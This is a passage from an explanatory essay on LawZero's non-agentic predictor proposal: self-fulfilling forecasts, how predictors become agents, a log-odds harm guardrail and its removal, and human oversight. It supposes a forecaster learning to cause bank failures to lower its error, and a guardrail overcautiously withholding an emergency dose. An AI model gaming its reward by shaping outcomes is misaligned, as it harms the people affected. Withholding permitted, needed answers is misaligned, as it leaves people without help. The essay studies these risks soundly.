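If developers rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts were after publication, they could push it towards the worse answer. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. For a correct forecast p, the average error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.02 for the 98% forecast. The 98% forecast has the lower error because panic makes the bank's future easier to predict. The system could therefore learn to cause bank failures even if nobody gave it a goal that mentions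 banks.

The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking for the probability on the assumption that nobody sees the answer. In the example, the answer would probably be 10%, since no forecast would frighten the customers. But such an answer can be wrong once people do see it. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam, but publishing a forecast of 50% or more would persuade drivers to avoid it and cut the chance to 10%. The hidden forecast is 80%, and publishing it would make the true chance 10%. No published forecast would be correct, and the closest, just under 50%, would still be about 30 points too low.

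The safety case handles publication separately. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. Ordinary code that people can inspect would then select an announcement by an explicit rule, such as choosing the self-consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can pick the one that comes closest. Under the lower-risk rule, the code would publish 10% for the bank.

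Knowledge alone doesn't give a system built without goals a goal, but it can leave a choice that requires one. If the designers don't write a rule for that choice, something else will determine it, perhaps an accident of training.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone who can question a good predictor can build an agent around it, much as Armstrong imagined connecting an oracle to an AI with a goal. A short program can repeatedly ask the predictor what would best serve the user's goal, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next question. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a user could build such an agent deliberately or by accident.

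Even without such a program, a tool's advice may lead people to build an agent. The online essay *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a powerful AI how best to achieve a goal, the answer may well be to let the AI do it, since the AI is one of the most useful resources available. The system can recommend this without wanting freedom, because the advice follows from the user's goal.

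Another essay, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, warns that systems which can plan but have no goals will make later agents more dangerous, because those agents will be able to use the planning skill already developed. It suggests it might be safer to slow down work on such planners and build agents sooner, while they are weaker. This would bring forward the systems LawZero wants to avoid, but the essay is right that harmless knowledge can become dangerous when someone else adds a goal.

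LawZero's main defence is a guardrail, a second use of the predictor to estimate whether an answer or action would cause harm. In the safety case, the guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With natural logarithms and a limit of 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3%, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, but allow one that raises it from 1% to 2%, which adds about 0.7. Three rises of 0.7 in a row would take the risk from 1% to nearly 8%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable steps can add up, and say that developers must also check the total.

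The guardrail protects people only while someone keeps it running, and a person with a full copy of the system could remove the guardrail. Bengio says that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and needs strong governance, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). So even if LawZero's theorem held perfectly, people could easily add goals to the system's knowledge.

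### Who is responsible for the decision

When a system has no goals, the quality of a decision depends on both the system's predictions and the people who supply the goals. Its builders may be at fault if it underestimates the risk to the patient with the rash. But if it correctly reports a 21% risk and a hospital manager orders the dose to save money, better predictions would not have improved the manager's goal.

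Long before anyone asks a question, some of these people have to define harm, set the limit for the guardrail, and write the rule that picks between two self-consistent forecasts. The safety case leaves the definition of harm to people and includes no claim that they will get it right. A company that chooses to sell the predictor without a guardrail shares responsibility for misuse it could have foreseen.

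Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Gwern compares people who supervise capable machines with drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the ability to notice its mistakes. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may be formally responsible for all of them while hardly considering any. The decisions then mostly serve the goals of whoever wrote the questions and set the limits.

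Refusing to answer can also be harmful. LawZero's guardrail treats withholding an answer as the cautious option, which is usually right for a question about explosives but may be wrong when a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis, in which people would have to decide how much risk from a wrong answer to accept to avoid the harm of giving none.
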